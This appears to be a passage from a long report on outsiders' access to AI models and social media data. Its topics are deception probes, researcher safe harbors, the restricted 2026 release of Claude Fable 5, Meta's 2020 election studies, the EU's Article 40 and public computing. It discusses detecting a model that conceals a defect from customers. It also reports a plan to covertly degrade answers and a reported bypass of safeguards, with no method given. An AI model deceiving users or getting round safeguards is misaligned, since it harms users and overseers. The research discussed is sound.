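At AL1, the group might happen to find written reasoning in which the model says the customer must not learn about the defect. If the written reasoning looks innocent, though, the group has learned little, because such explanations are unreliable. At AL2, if the model assigns the true answer a probability of 40%, that suggests it had the information but doesn't establish that it believed the answer.

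Even AL3 would leave some doubt. Suppose the model gives 1,000 answers, of which it represents 20 as false, and the probe is right 95% of the time. The probe will catch 19 of the 20 but also flag 49 of the other 980, so only 28% of its flags will be correct. The probe might also have learned to detect something that often accompanies falsehood, such as claims that people tend to dispute. Altering the model's internal activity helps to test for this, and details of the training data would help to rule out that the model had learned a common mistake.

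It is unclear whether the group could run its probe at AL2, because Charnock and colleagues exclude internal activity from that level, while Hurel and colleagues include a selected part of it. A company could follow either definition and truthfully say that it offered AL2.

Shevlane's first arrangement may suit this project best. The group could develop the probe on an open model, send the code to the company and get back only the probe's accuracy and the number of answers it flagged. The weights and the raw activity would never leave the company. The group would have to trust the company to run the unaltered code on the right model, which is uncomfortable because the study tests whether the company's own product deceives people.

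### Who gets in

Access in early 2026 was mostly for evaluators. OpenAI subsidized API use for academics, which made studies cheaper but gave researchers no deeper access to the models. It also ran a network of outside testers, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. OpenAI selected the members and commissioned their work, which for some was only five to ten hours a year. In February 2026 it added Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives vetted security researchers models that refuse fewer requests.

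Access before release went mainly to specialists such as Apollo Research, METR (which measures what AI systems can do on their own), and the UK AI Security Institute, which assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Even they often had to hurry. Apollo and the institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas under the EU code 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations.

A university could presumably qualify as an evaluator under the code if it had the staff and security to test a model for serious risks. But the arrangement poorly suits a doctoral student studying how models represent truth. Evaluators test one model for dangers on a company's release schedule, whereas the student's question is about models in general and might take two years to answer. RUSI's suggested controls include security checks on evaluators before they get access. A specialist firm can prepare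 for these once and reuse that work with every client, but a department would have to do it for a single paper, which it might then be unable to publish. Bucknall and Trager acknowledge that confidentiality terms could restrict what researchers report, which matters far more to people who need publications to get a job.

Personal connections may also affect who gets access. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped people get into its programs, while applicants without contacts might never hear back. This impression comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, so it is weak evidence of favoritism but better evidence that the companies had not explained how they chose applicants.

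### Protection for people who use an ordinary account

Most academics who study a closed model use the same product as everyone else, and testing its safeguards can break the terms of service. Longpre and colleagues, a group of 23 mostly from American universities, report that companies have suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. They believe fear of suspension pushes researchers toward milder topics and makes them share findings only with friends. A suspension can also end a researcher's other projects, because studying a closed chatbot requires an account.

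They asked companies for two promises. A legal safe harbor would protect researchers from lawsuits over work done in good faith, if they followed rules on disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbor would protect their accounts from suspension. A company might worry that criminals would claim to be researchers, so the group suggested letting universities or nonprofits decide whose accounts to protect, or at least giving suspended researchers a proper appeal. Either option would take some of the decision away from the company whose product was being tested.

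In June 2024, three members of the group, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, took the idea to American policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*. They noted that Congress had encouraged protections for people who find security flaws but not yet for those who study AI safety. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection and that company policies often discouraged outside testing.

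In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with people who find flaws in their software, announced a voluntary legal safe harbor for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it agree not to sue researchers over good-faith testing and to support them if someone else sues. The US Justice Department had stopped prosecuting good-faith security research in 2022, but HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the department's policy did not necessarily cover all AI research. For example, a study of whether a chatbot misleads customers may involve no security flaw.

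CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control of their own research programs. Anthropic's disclosure policy covered testing done solely to find a reportable vulnerability and asked researchers to coordinate the timing of publication with the company. That rule is sensible for a flaw that criminals could exploit immediately, but it offers less to an academic whose finding is embarrassing rather than dangerous. A safe harbor also protects only the access a researcher already has, so the group with the probe could safely show that the product contradicts itself but would still have no way to examine the model's internals.

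## Claude Fable 5: access restricted and restored in 2026

Proposals for structured access assume that researchers can at least buy an ordinary account. In June 2026 that became uncertain for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9 as its most capable public model. The company had secretly limited the model's help with some AI development, and it dropped the secrecy a day later after researchers protested. On June 12 the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic shut it off for everyone until July 1.

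### Limits that users could not see

Anthropic released the same model in two forms. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a program for defending important software. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests. If a classifier detects a request about hacking or risky biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice.

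Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety document of more than 300 pages, also described limits on "frontier LLM development", which included building the systems that train large models and designing AI chips. At first, Fable 5 was to give worse answers to such requests without notifying users. The original passage, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, listed three possible methods: changing the user's prompt, adding a direction to the model's internal activity, and attaching a small trained adapter. Researchers had used the last two to study emergent misalignment.

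Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The limits could still affect those few organizations heavily. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organizations, and these sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would affect 30% of their requests (0.03 / 0.1). The true share is probably lower, because AI developers probably send far more traffic than average.

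Anthropic's main worry was that Fable 5 would speed up other developers whose models pose similar risks but have weaker safeguards, though it admitted it was unsure how severe this danger was. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to build competing models. Anthropic hid the limit so that it could release the model sooner. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), it explained that a visible limit takes longer to make robust because users can probe it, and that a hidden one could be narrower and raise fewer false alarms.

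Goldman (2026) collected the objections in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling" and the company "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow.

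Howard's objection is the hardest to answer. If the danger is rapid AI progress in general, limits that exempt Anthropic do little about it. They make more sense to someone who trusts Anthropic's safeguards more than its rivals'. But a company that only wanted to hold back competitors could have imposed the same limits. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that critics suspected this motive. One way to test the suspicion is to see whether Anthropic exempts researchers unlikely to compete with it, such as most academics.

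Late on June 10, Anthropic apologized, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and promised that requests caught by these limits would visibly go to Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Lambert, in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, expected Anthropic to restrict AI research eventually, but had lost more trust over the silent manipulation than he would have over an open restriction.

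The change matters for anyone measuring what a model can do. Suppose a university group gives 100 AI development tasks to Fable 5 to find out how close such models are to doing this work alone. The model would solve 80 without limits, but a hidden limit halves its success rate on 50 of them. The group records a score of 60 and underestimates the model. With a visible limit, the group knows that Opus 4.8 answered those 50 tasks and can leave them out, but it still can't measure Fable 5 on them.

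Visible limits also catch more innocent requests. One reader of Lambert's post had triggered a classifier by asking why a 2012 paper on reinforcement learning had inspired so little later work. Anthropic meant to leave most AI research alone, and groups that test finished models should seldom run into the limits on AI development, but groups that train open models from scratch would run into them often. University safety research relies on such models, as Blank and colleagues' study of sycophancy did, so the limits could indirectly hurt it.

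### The export directive

The government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the directive covered all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. Its older models stayed available.

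The letter cited national security but gave no details. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it came after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other public models already offered the abilities in question, and that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set by law.

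The Center for AI Safety was less sympathetic. Anthropic had judged the model too dangerous to release to the public without safeguards, so a government could reasonably worry about an easy way around them. The dispute therefore depends on how serious this bypass was, and most of the public evidence on that comes from Anthropic.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organizations. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 began to return worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had added a classifier to block the reported method, but the classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often. On August 7 Anthropic relaxed the biology safeguards, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests passed to another model by about 85%.

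A researcher who tested Fable 5 on June 11 and again in August would have tested it with different filters. In an article on the next version, IntuitionLabs advises life scientists to record the exact model, the time and every switch to another model, and to repeat important analyses. This helps explain a changed result, but researchers still cannot go back to the earlier product.

### Nationality and the university

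Because Anthropic cut off everyone, nobody had to apply the nationality rule. The rule would have been especially hard on universities. In recent years, more than half of computing doctorates at American universities have gone to foreign students on temporary visas. A professor sharing a Fable 5 account with a typical research group would have had to exclude some of its members or have the whole group use an older model.

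A university would also have needed a way to enforce the rule. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality. A company can limit a tool to one team and check its members' nationality. That would be harder in a university department, where students and visitors come and go and people from several institutions often work on the same project.

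At universities abroad, only American staff would have kept access. Under such a rule, any Americans in the group that discovered emergent misalignment could have run the experiments but could not have let their foreign colleagues use the model.

### Special access for some researchers

Lambert wanted Anthropic to give academics and nonprofit researchers access without the safeguards, after checking who they were. Anthropic was already planning similar access for other fields. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported at the launch that the company was working on a standard program for vetted users of Mythos 5, with no clear timeline. In the system card, Anthropic also promised vetted biologists access to abilities that Fable 5 blocks.

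In August, Anthropic said it had enrolled the first participants in a biology program it was setting up with the US government. This became the Life Sciences Verification Program, which was still invitation-only in September, according to IntuitionLabs. Security teams can apply to a separate program. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the newer model of that name as available to vetted organizations in both biology and security.

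Anthropic does not appear to have opened an equivalent program for AI researchers, though it had not clearly promised one. This gives the critics' suspicion only a little support. Checking academics' identities would not keep their findings from Anthropic's competitors, because an academic who uses Fable 5 to find a better way of training models will normally publish it.

A company willing to grant access may not have the final say either. In July, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relayed a CNBC report that new partners in Glasswing and in OpenAI's similar program, Daybreak, needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed that.

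### The model access gap

In late June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, an online essay called *Model access for third-parties* named the wider problem the "model access gap", meaning the difference between the models a company's staff can use or study and those open to outsiders. The outsiders it discusses are safety researchers, including academics, rather than the general public. It predicts that AI will soon do much of their work, with donors paying for it, and suggests that equal access to models might help them more than having ten times as many staff.

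It gives five causes of the gap, starting with the one it expects to be most severe:

- companies may never release their best models;
- they may release them months after their own staff get them;
- safeguards may block outsiders but not staff;
- prices and usage limits may stop outsiders from running a model as much as staff do;
- staff can fine-tune a model for their own tasks, while outsiders often cannot.

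The argument about delay is mathematical. Let U(T) be how many times faster software research goes with the best model at time T than with no AI help. If outsiders get each model after a delay δ, insiders have an advantage of

U(T) / U(T − δ).

If U doubles every six months, a three-month delay always gives insiders an advantage of a factor of about 1.4. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, the advantage from the same delay grows. The essay illustrates this with figures from the AI Futures model, a forecast. The last two columns of the table divide the speedup from the newest model by that from the older one.

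| Date | Newest model | Three months older | Six months older | Insiders' advantage, three-month delay | Insiders' advantage, six-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8× | 2× | 1.5× | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| February 2029 | 84× | 9× | 3.3× | 9 | 25 |
| May 2029 | 1,700× | 84× | 9× | 20 | 189 |

The essay's summary is that the advantage might grow from 2 to 60. These numbers are only as reliable as the forecast, and a 1,700-fold speedup is an extraordinary prediction. According to the essay, the table also probably overstates the gap, because AI speeds up much of outsiders' work less than it speeds up software research. The more general point, that a fixed delay hurts outsiders more when progress accelerates, is sounder. By the essay's own account, successive models before Mythos were similar enough that waiting a few weeks did little harm.

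On the first cause, it put the chance that the Mythos generation would be the last on general sale at perhaps 10%. A commenter doubted this, arguing that companies need better products to keep revenue growing. So far the commenter has been right about Anthropic, which released Fable 5.1 to the public on September 1.

The essay probably underestimated the problem of safeguards. It predicted they would matter little because no outside safety researcher had complained, but complaints soon appeared in the comments. One researcher reported that safeguards against hacking had become a huge problem for work on AI control, which looks for ways to keep a model in check even if it is hostile. A METR staff member wrote that always having to work under Fable's safeguards would badly hurt METR's ability to measure how well AI does AI research. According to another comment, Apollo Research had no access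 to Fable 5 without the limits on AI development. METR and Apollo have closer ties to the companies than most university departments do.

### Using a model and studying it

One reply to the essay distinguished two kinds of access and rated them about equally important. Researchers can use a model to do their work faster, for instance by having it write code, or they can study the model itself. For studying the model, according to the reply, it is much more important to be able to fine-tune it, see its internal activity and write the start of an answer for it to continue.

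The two needs can conflict. A biologist who wants Fable 5 to analyze data would like it to refuse as little as possible. A researcher studying why it refuses needs those refusals left in place, and needs to change other things one at a time. The biologist will usually want the newest model, while the researcher studying refusals may want an old one that stays the same for two years. The essay was about using models, so it ranked fine-tuning last among its five causes. For someone who studies models, fine-tuning belongs near the top, as the discovery of emergent misalignment showed.

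The reply also gave a reason for optimism. As models become more dangerous, companies will want to rely less on trusting their employees, so they should build fine-tuning services that leak few secrets and resist misuse by insiders. Opening such services to outsiders would then be cheaper. This is plausible, but OpenAI moved in the opposite direction when it decided to close its public fine-tuning service.

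In late July, OpenAI announced a program to give 100,000 academic researchers free access to its leading models through 2027, starting with 10,000 over the summer (OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*). Each could invite up to four collaborators. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) compared a place in the program to a year of the $200-a-month plan, which would cost $2,400.

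The offer has since become less generous. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, grants approved after November 16 provide seats on the cheaper Plus plan, and researchers approved through the standard route get three seats for up to 12 months. Only faculty and postdoctoral researchers can apply.

The program is a real help to researchers who use models. It lowers cost, the fourth cause of the gap, and a safety group could use Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to write software for an experiment on an open-weight model. But it adds very little for researchers who study OpenAI's own models. It covers ChatGPT and Codex, and its listed benefits do not include fine-tuning, access to models' internal activity, reduced safeguards or continued access to old versions. The eligible fields include computer science and biology but not psychology, which excludes many of the people best placed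 to study how chatbots affect their users. OpenAI may also study how participants use ChatGPT.

Anthropic made a similar offer in August, with 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientists and up to $50,000 in credits per project. Both companies presented their programs as support for scientific discovery, so calling them failed attempts to provide access for safety research would be unfair. But 100,000 free accounts do not mean that 100,000 researchers can examine a frontier model.

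### Britain's AI Security Institute

Even a government body can lose access to models it is supposed to study. The UK AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release. On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep their new models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos 5.1 earlier that month.

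A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. A Reuters report, carried in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), said more specifically that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners. That is a reasonable aim for a model that is good at hacking, but if the American review lasts until the release date, the British testers have no time to find faults before the public gets the model.

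On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. By then Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol had been public for nearly three weeks. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes the change to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Few universities could get a minister to lobby for them. Under the new position, American developers may give the institute early access but are not required to (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026).

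## Facebook and Instagram in 2020: research inside a company's platform

Outsiders find it especially hard to get AI companies' records of how people use their models, and social media researchers have had the same problem for much longer. Meta holds the records of what people see and do on Facebook and Instagram, and only Meta can change some users' feeds to test how the feed affects them. During the 2020 US presidential election, it let a group of academics run such tests. The resulting studies are careful, but researchers still dispute how independent they were.

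### The terms

Researchers at Meta started the partnership with Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who chose 15 more academics. The academics proposed and selected the research questions and study designs, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. It could not block a paper because of its findings, and the academic lead authors made the final decisions about the text.

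Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from it. Clegg (2023), Meta's president of global affairs, stressed this in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*. Academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which lets them handle raw data. Because these academics stayed off the payroll, they never had the raw records of individual users. They could check the code and watch Meta's researchers run it on a shared screen, and they received data on the whole platform only as totals.

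The team registered its hypotheses and analysis plans before the data became available, so that nobody could pick out a favorable result afterward and present it as planned. Meta also agreed to put de-identified data in an archive at the University of Michigan, where other researchers could repeat the analysis.

### Three changes to the feed

The first three experiments, published in July 2023, each changed the feeds of some consenting users for three months around the election and left a control group's feeds unchanged. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) showed users the newest posts first instead of using the usual ranking. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) removed reshared posts. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) showed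 users fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. The table gives the results for Facebook.

| Change | Participants | Effect on what people saw | Time on Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | Over 20,000, and about as many on Instagram | Content from untrustworthy sources up 69%, uncivil posts down 43% | Down about 21% |
| No reshared posts | Drawn from 193,880 consenting users | Political news down by more than half, content from untrustworthy sources down 31% | Down about 5% |
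| Fewer like-minded posts | 23,377 | Like-minded sources down from 53.7% to 36.2% of views | No clear change |

The participant numbers for the first two experiments come from Columbia Journalism Review and Iyer (2023), *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Some of the large percentages are changes in small amounts of content. For example, untrustworthy sources made up 2.6% of an ordinary Facebook feed, so a 69% increase brings them to about 4.4%.

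None of the changes had a detectable effect on political polarization, including how much people disliked supporters of the other party. People who saw no reshared posts knew less about the news, although this may not hold for all Facebook users.

The third experiment produced the most precise null result. Nyhan's team could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on any of eight main attitudes. An effect of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The team also looked for effects in particular groups, such as people with extreme views, and found none in 272 comparisons. Users were more likely than before to click on or respond to the like-minded posts they still saw.

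The project later published two other experiments, both covering the six weeks before the election. In one, some users deactivated Facebook or Instagram. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* describes the other, which removed political ads from some users' feeds and found no detectable effect on turnout, polarization or opinions of the candidates.

### What the results could show

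Clegg presented the first papers as further evidence that Meta's platforms alone do not cause harmful polarization or have meaningful effects on political attitudes. That claim is broader than the experiments support. They tested three months of a changed feed in one country, on people many of whom had used Facebook for years, during an election in which few people were likely to change their minds. Nyhan and colleagues also point out that reducing like-minded content may not undo the harm that increasing it would cause. They chose not to test an increase because it might have harmed participants.

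A later experiment on X suggests that this gap is serious. According to PsyPost, researchers working independently of the company found that the feed algorithm shifted political opinions to the right. They suspected that first exposure to an algorithm has lasting effects, which would explain why turning one off does so little. The result does not contradict Meta's experiments, since X and Facebook are different platforms, but it makes it harder to generalize Meta's findings to other feed algorithms.

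Critics also object to the statistical tests. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) discusses the deactivation experiment, in which leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. If deactivation had no effect, the chance of seeing a difference this large was 1.5%, which would normally count as significant. After the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes, the figure was 7.6%, above the usual cutoff of 5%. Meta had used a cutoff of 10% in a study of Facebook's benefits to well-being.

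The correction is sound, because a study with many outcomes will usually produce a few striking results by chance. The academics controlled the analysis, so the stricter test is not evidence that Meta interfered. But if studies of benefits use looser tests than studies of harms, published research will make a product look better than it is.

### Independence by permission

The project had an official observer, Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Wagner attended 350 online meetings, conducted 41 interviews and read drafts, emails and reviews. He judged the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path breaking", but he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not think other academics should copy it.

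Wagner told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that some academics had wanted to invent new versions of the feed that Facebook might later adopt, and that Meta refused. Meta may have considered this impractical, and the terms allowed it to refuse on those grounds. The academics could choose only among experiments that Meta was willing to build, so a design that might have reduced polarization was never tested.

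The academics also did not always know what they could ask for. The academics leading one paper wanted data on who followed whom, and Meta said no. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that network data would have been possible, because another team in the project was using some. This may have been a misunderstanding, but former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully and were unlikely to volunteer more. An academic studying a closed AI model could have the same difficulty if the company doesn't say which versions and internal tools exist.

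Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments first and told Wagner that these were probably the least likely to find large effects. The academics had good reasons to agree, because the experiments were the quickest to analyze and the easiest to publish in a leading journal. But as a result, the first headlines reported that Facebook had not changed people's politics, while a broader study of information on Facebook had to wait.

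I think Wagner's verdict is fair. The terms protected what the academics wrote about their experiments, which is where people usually look for interference, but they protected the choice of experiments much less.

### The emergency changes

In September 2024, a group led by Chhandak Bagchi of the University of Massachusetts Amherst pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed during the chronological feed experiment. Meta made these "break-glass" changes to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election. The experiment's control group had therefore used an unusually cautious version of the algorithm for part of the study.

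Bagchi's team used another dataset from Meta to count views of news from trustworthy and untrustworthy outlets. The share from untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% from November 3, 2020 to March 8, 2021. The experiment ran from September 24 to December 23, so 51 of its 91 days fell within that period.

Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. A rough calculation shows how much of this the emergency changes could explain. Call the amount in the chronological feed 100, so that the algorithmic feed had 59.1. If the changes cut untrustworthy content by 24% for 51 days and had no effect on the other 40, the average cut was about 13%. Without it, the algorithmic feed would have had

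59.1 / 0.87 ≈ 68,

or 32% less than the chronological feed. If the changes had applied throughout, the figure would be 59.1 / 0.76 ≈ 78, or 22% less. The two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, so these numbers are only illustrative. They suggest that Facebook's ordinary algorithm still showed less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, but by a smaller margin than the paper reported.

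The effect on the polarization result is harder to estimate. If Facebook's ordinary feed makes people angrier at their opponents and the emergency version does not, an experiment that used the emergency version as its control would miss that increase in anger.

Guess's team acknowledged in reply that the results "might have been different" with another algorithm, but stood by the findings. Meta said it had told the researchers about the changes at the time (Graham, 2024, *Is big tech harming society?*). *Science* published an editorial to alert the paper's readers to the concern, though its editor in chief, Holden Thorp, said no correction was warranted (Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, a repost of a Wall Street Journal story). *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a response to two of the project's academics, objects that none of the original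 papers explicitly mentioned the measures. If Meta's account is right, the academics share responsibility for that omission.

There is no good evidence that Meta made the changes to improve the study's results, and the disputed election gave it an obvious reason to make them. But registering the study in advance restricted only the researchers, so Meta could still change the product they were studying. Bagchi and colleagues want platforms to disclose major changes to their algorithms. The public still cannot tell when most of these changes happened. AI companies could create the same problem by updating a chatbot during a study, or by adding hidden limits like those Anthropic briefly placed on Fable 5.

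A study of the 2020 feed, however well done, would now be out of date. Reactions to posts by 40 news organizations fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024 as Facebook showed less news, according to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025). The four papers appeared nearly three years after the election. In *What Did We Learn About Political Communication from the Meta2020 Partnership?*, Munger (2025) sees a tension between such precise estimates and knowledge that applies more broadly.

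### Who else has ties to the companies

The 2020 project was open about Meta's role, but much other research on social media is less open about its ties to industry. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals for industry ties, defined as funding from, employment by or joint work with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. A paper counted if at least one author had a tie recent enough for the journal's rules to require disclosure, which meant within three to five years.

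By this measure, 49% of the papers had ties, but only 20% disclosed one anywhere in the text. Of 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that the team found in public records. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had a tie, and the top 10% accounted for 79% of all years of company funding and collaboration. Authors who published often in these journals were much more likely to have a tie.

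The team also identified 80 academics who had edited 167 of the papers, and 34% of these editors had a tie. None of the published papers disclosed an editor's tie. About 11% of the papers handled by editors with ties were by their own recent coauthors, but the team found no editor without ties who had handled a coauthor's paper. Among 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named, about 30% had a recent tie.

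The team combined these figures to estimate how many papers had a tie at any stage. It knew of ties among the authors or editors of 194 papers. For the other 101, suppose that each paper had two reviewers and each reviewer had a 30% chance of a tie. The chance that at least one had a tie would be

1 − 0.7² = 51%,

which adds about 52 papers and brings the total to roughly 83%. The team's own estimate is 79.9%, with a likely range of 74% to 85%. This is the source of its claim that only about one paper in five is free of industry influence.

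"Influence" is too strong a word for what the team counted. An author who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee counts as having a tie, even if the new paper is about Facebook and criticizes it. One such author among 20 is enough for the paper to count. The last step of the estimate also relies on a few reviewers who volunteered their names and may not be typical. The 49% figure for authors is much more reliable because the team checked every funding and employment tie by hand.

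Other errors lower the count, so the true number of papers with ties could easily be higher. The team compared editors' CVs with the public records, and the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Unrestricted gifts, consulting and shares are also hard to detect. Other researchers cannot fully check the count, because the team withheld its data to avoid identifying individuals.

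Papers with and without ties tended to cover different topics. The team sorted the papers into five groups by the sources they cited. Ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms themselves shape what spreads. They were about as common as expected in the other three groups, which covered mental health, social networks and political behavior. Companies would probably prefer research that attributes problems to users rather than to the product, so the pattern may reflect their influence.

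Bak-Coleman's team did not establish that the companies caused the difference. The companies may fund people who already study misinformation, or those people may need company data more often. Studies of drug makers have found that sponsored research tends to favor the sponsor's product, but the team did not test whether papers with ties reached conclusions more favorable to the companies. Even so, companies can affect what a field learns by funding some honest researchers and not others. Papers with ties also received about twice as much attention from other academics, the news, and policymakers.

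### A legal right to data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a way to get data without relying on a company's goodwill. It applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which means they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher who wants data that is not public applies to a national regulator. For Meta this is Ireland's, because the company has its European headquarters there, though researchers can also apply through the regulator in their own country. Applicants must:

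- belong to a research organization and be independent of commercial interests;
- disclose who is funding the work;
- show that they need the data to study a "systemic risk", such as harm to elections or public health, or the measures a platform takes against one;
- protect the data and any personal information in it;
- publish the results free of charge.

If the regulator approves the application, it sends a formal request to the platform. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, and can do so only if it doesn't have the data or if sharing the data would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. The platform must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. In 2020, by contrast, Meta alone made the decision about privacy and legal risks.

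Researchers can also ask platforms directly for public data, such as posts that anyone can read. By July 2023, Meta was accepting applications from researchers to use its Content Library, which offered some of this data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access. The route to non-public data opened only on October 29, 2025, when the detailed rules took effect, so these early cases provide little evidence of how well that route works.

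Article 40 might have helped Bagchi's team, which could have asked for records of the emergency changes, or the academics who wanted data on who followed whom. But it would not have made the 2020 experiments possible, because it only gives researchers data. Experiments on a company's users, such as changing their feeds, would still require the company's permission.

### From platforms to AI models

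The comparison with AI is closest for research on how chatbots affect their users. Suppose a university group wants to know whether a less flattering chatbot makes people less likely to develop delusions. It would need a company to give different versions to randomly chosen users and share records of their conversations. The company could refuse to test some versions, change the standard version halfway through the study, and present a null result as proof that its product is safe.

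Research on a model itself differs from research on a platform. A developer can keep an exact copy of its model, and a university can run an open-weight model without asking permission, but nobody can rerun the 2020 election with a different feed, and an academic cannot download Facebook with its 231 million monthly American users. The objections to access also differ. Letting researchers read conversations threatens users' privacy, while giving them a closed model's weights creates a risk of theft. Removing names from the data reduces only the privacy risk.

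Article 40 does not cover AI models in themselves. A chatbot can be covered if the Commission designates it as a very large search engine, or perhaps if it is part of a designated platform, as Grok is part of X. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well above the threshold for designation. Designation would let academics request data on the risks the service creates, possibly including records of conversations. If they requested the model's weights or internal activity, the company would probably object that these are trade secrets.

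The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to help, so an academic could examine a closed model on the Commission's behalf. But the act gives academics no right to apply for access to study a question of their own.

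## Public computing for university researchers

Even with a legal right to data, universities need computing power. Governments and charities can provide some, and academics can use it to run open-weight models. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers time on computers around the country, while the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps large open-weight models running so that researchers can inspect them over the internet.

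### Time on other people's machines

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic science, launched NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024. NAIRR matches researchers with computing, data and models from public supercomputer centers and from companies, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. NSF counts more than 25 private partners and over 800 research projects. NAIRR had just over 500 projects when NSF was seeking a permanent operator, according to GovCIO Media's *NSF Moves to Establish Permanent National AI Research Hub*.

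NAIRR continued while the Trump administration cut other science funding, and a White House plan for AI backed a permanent operations center. The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but Government Executive (2026) reports that NSF is making the program a lasting part of its research infrastructure.

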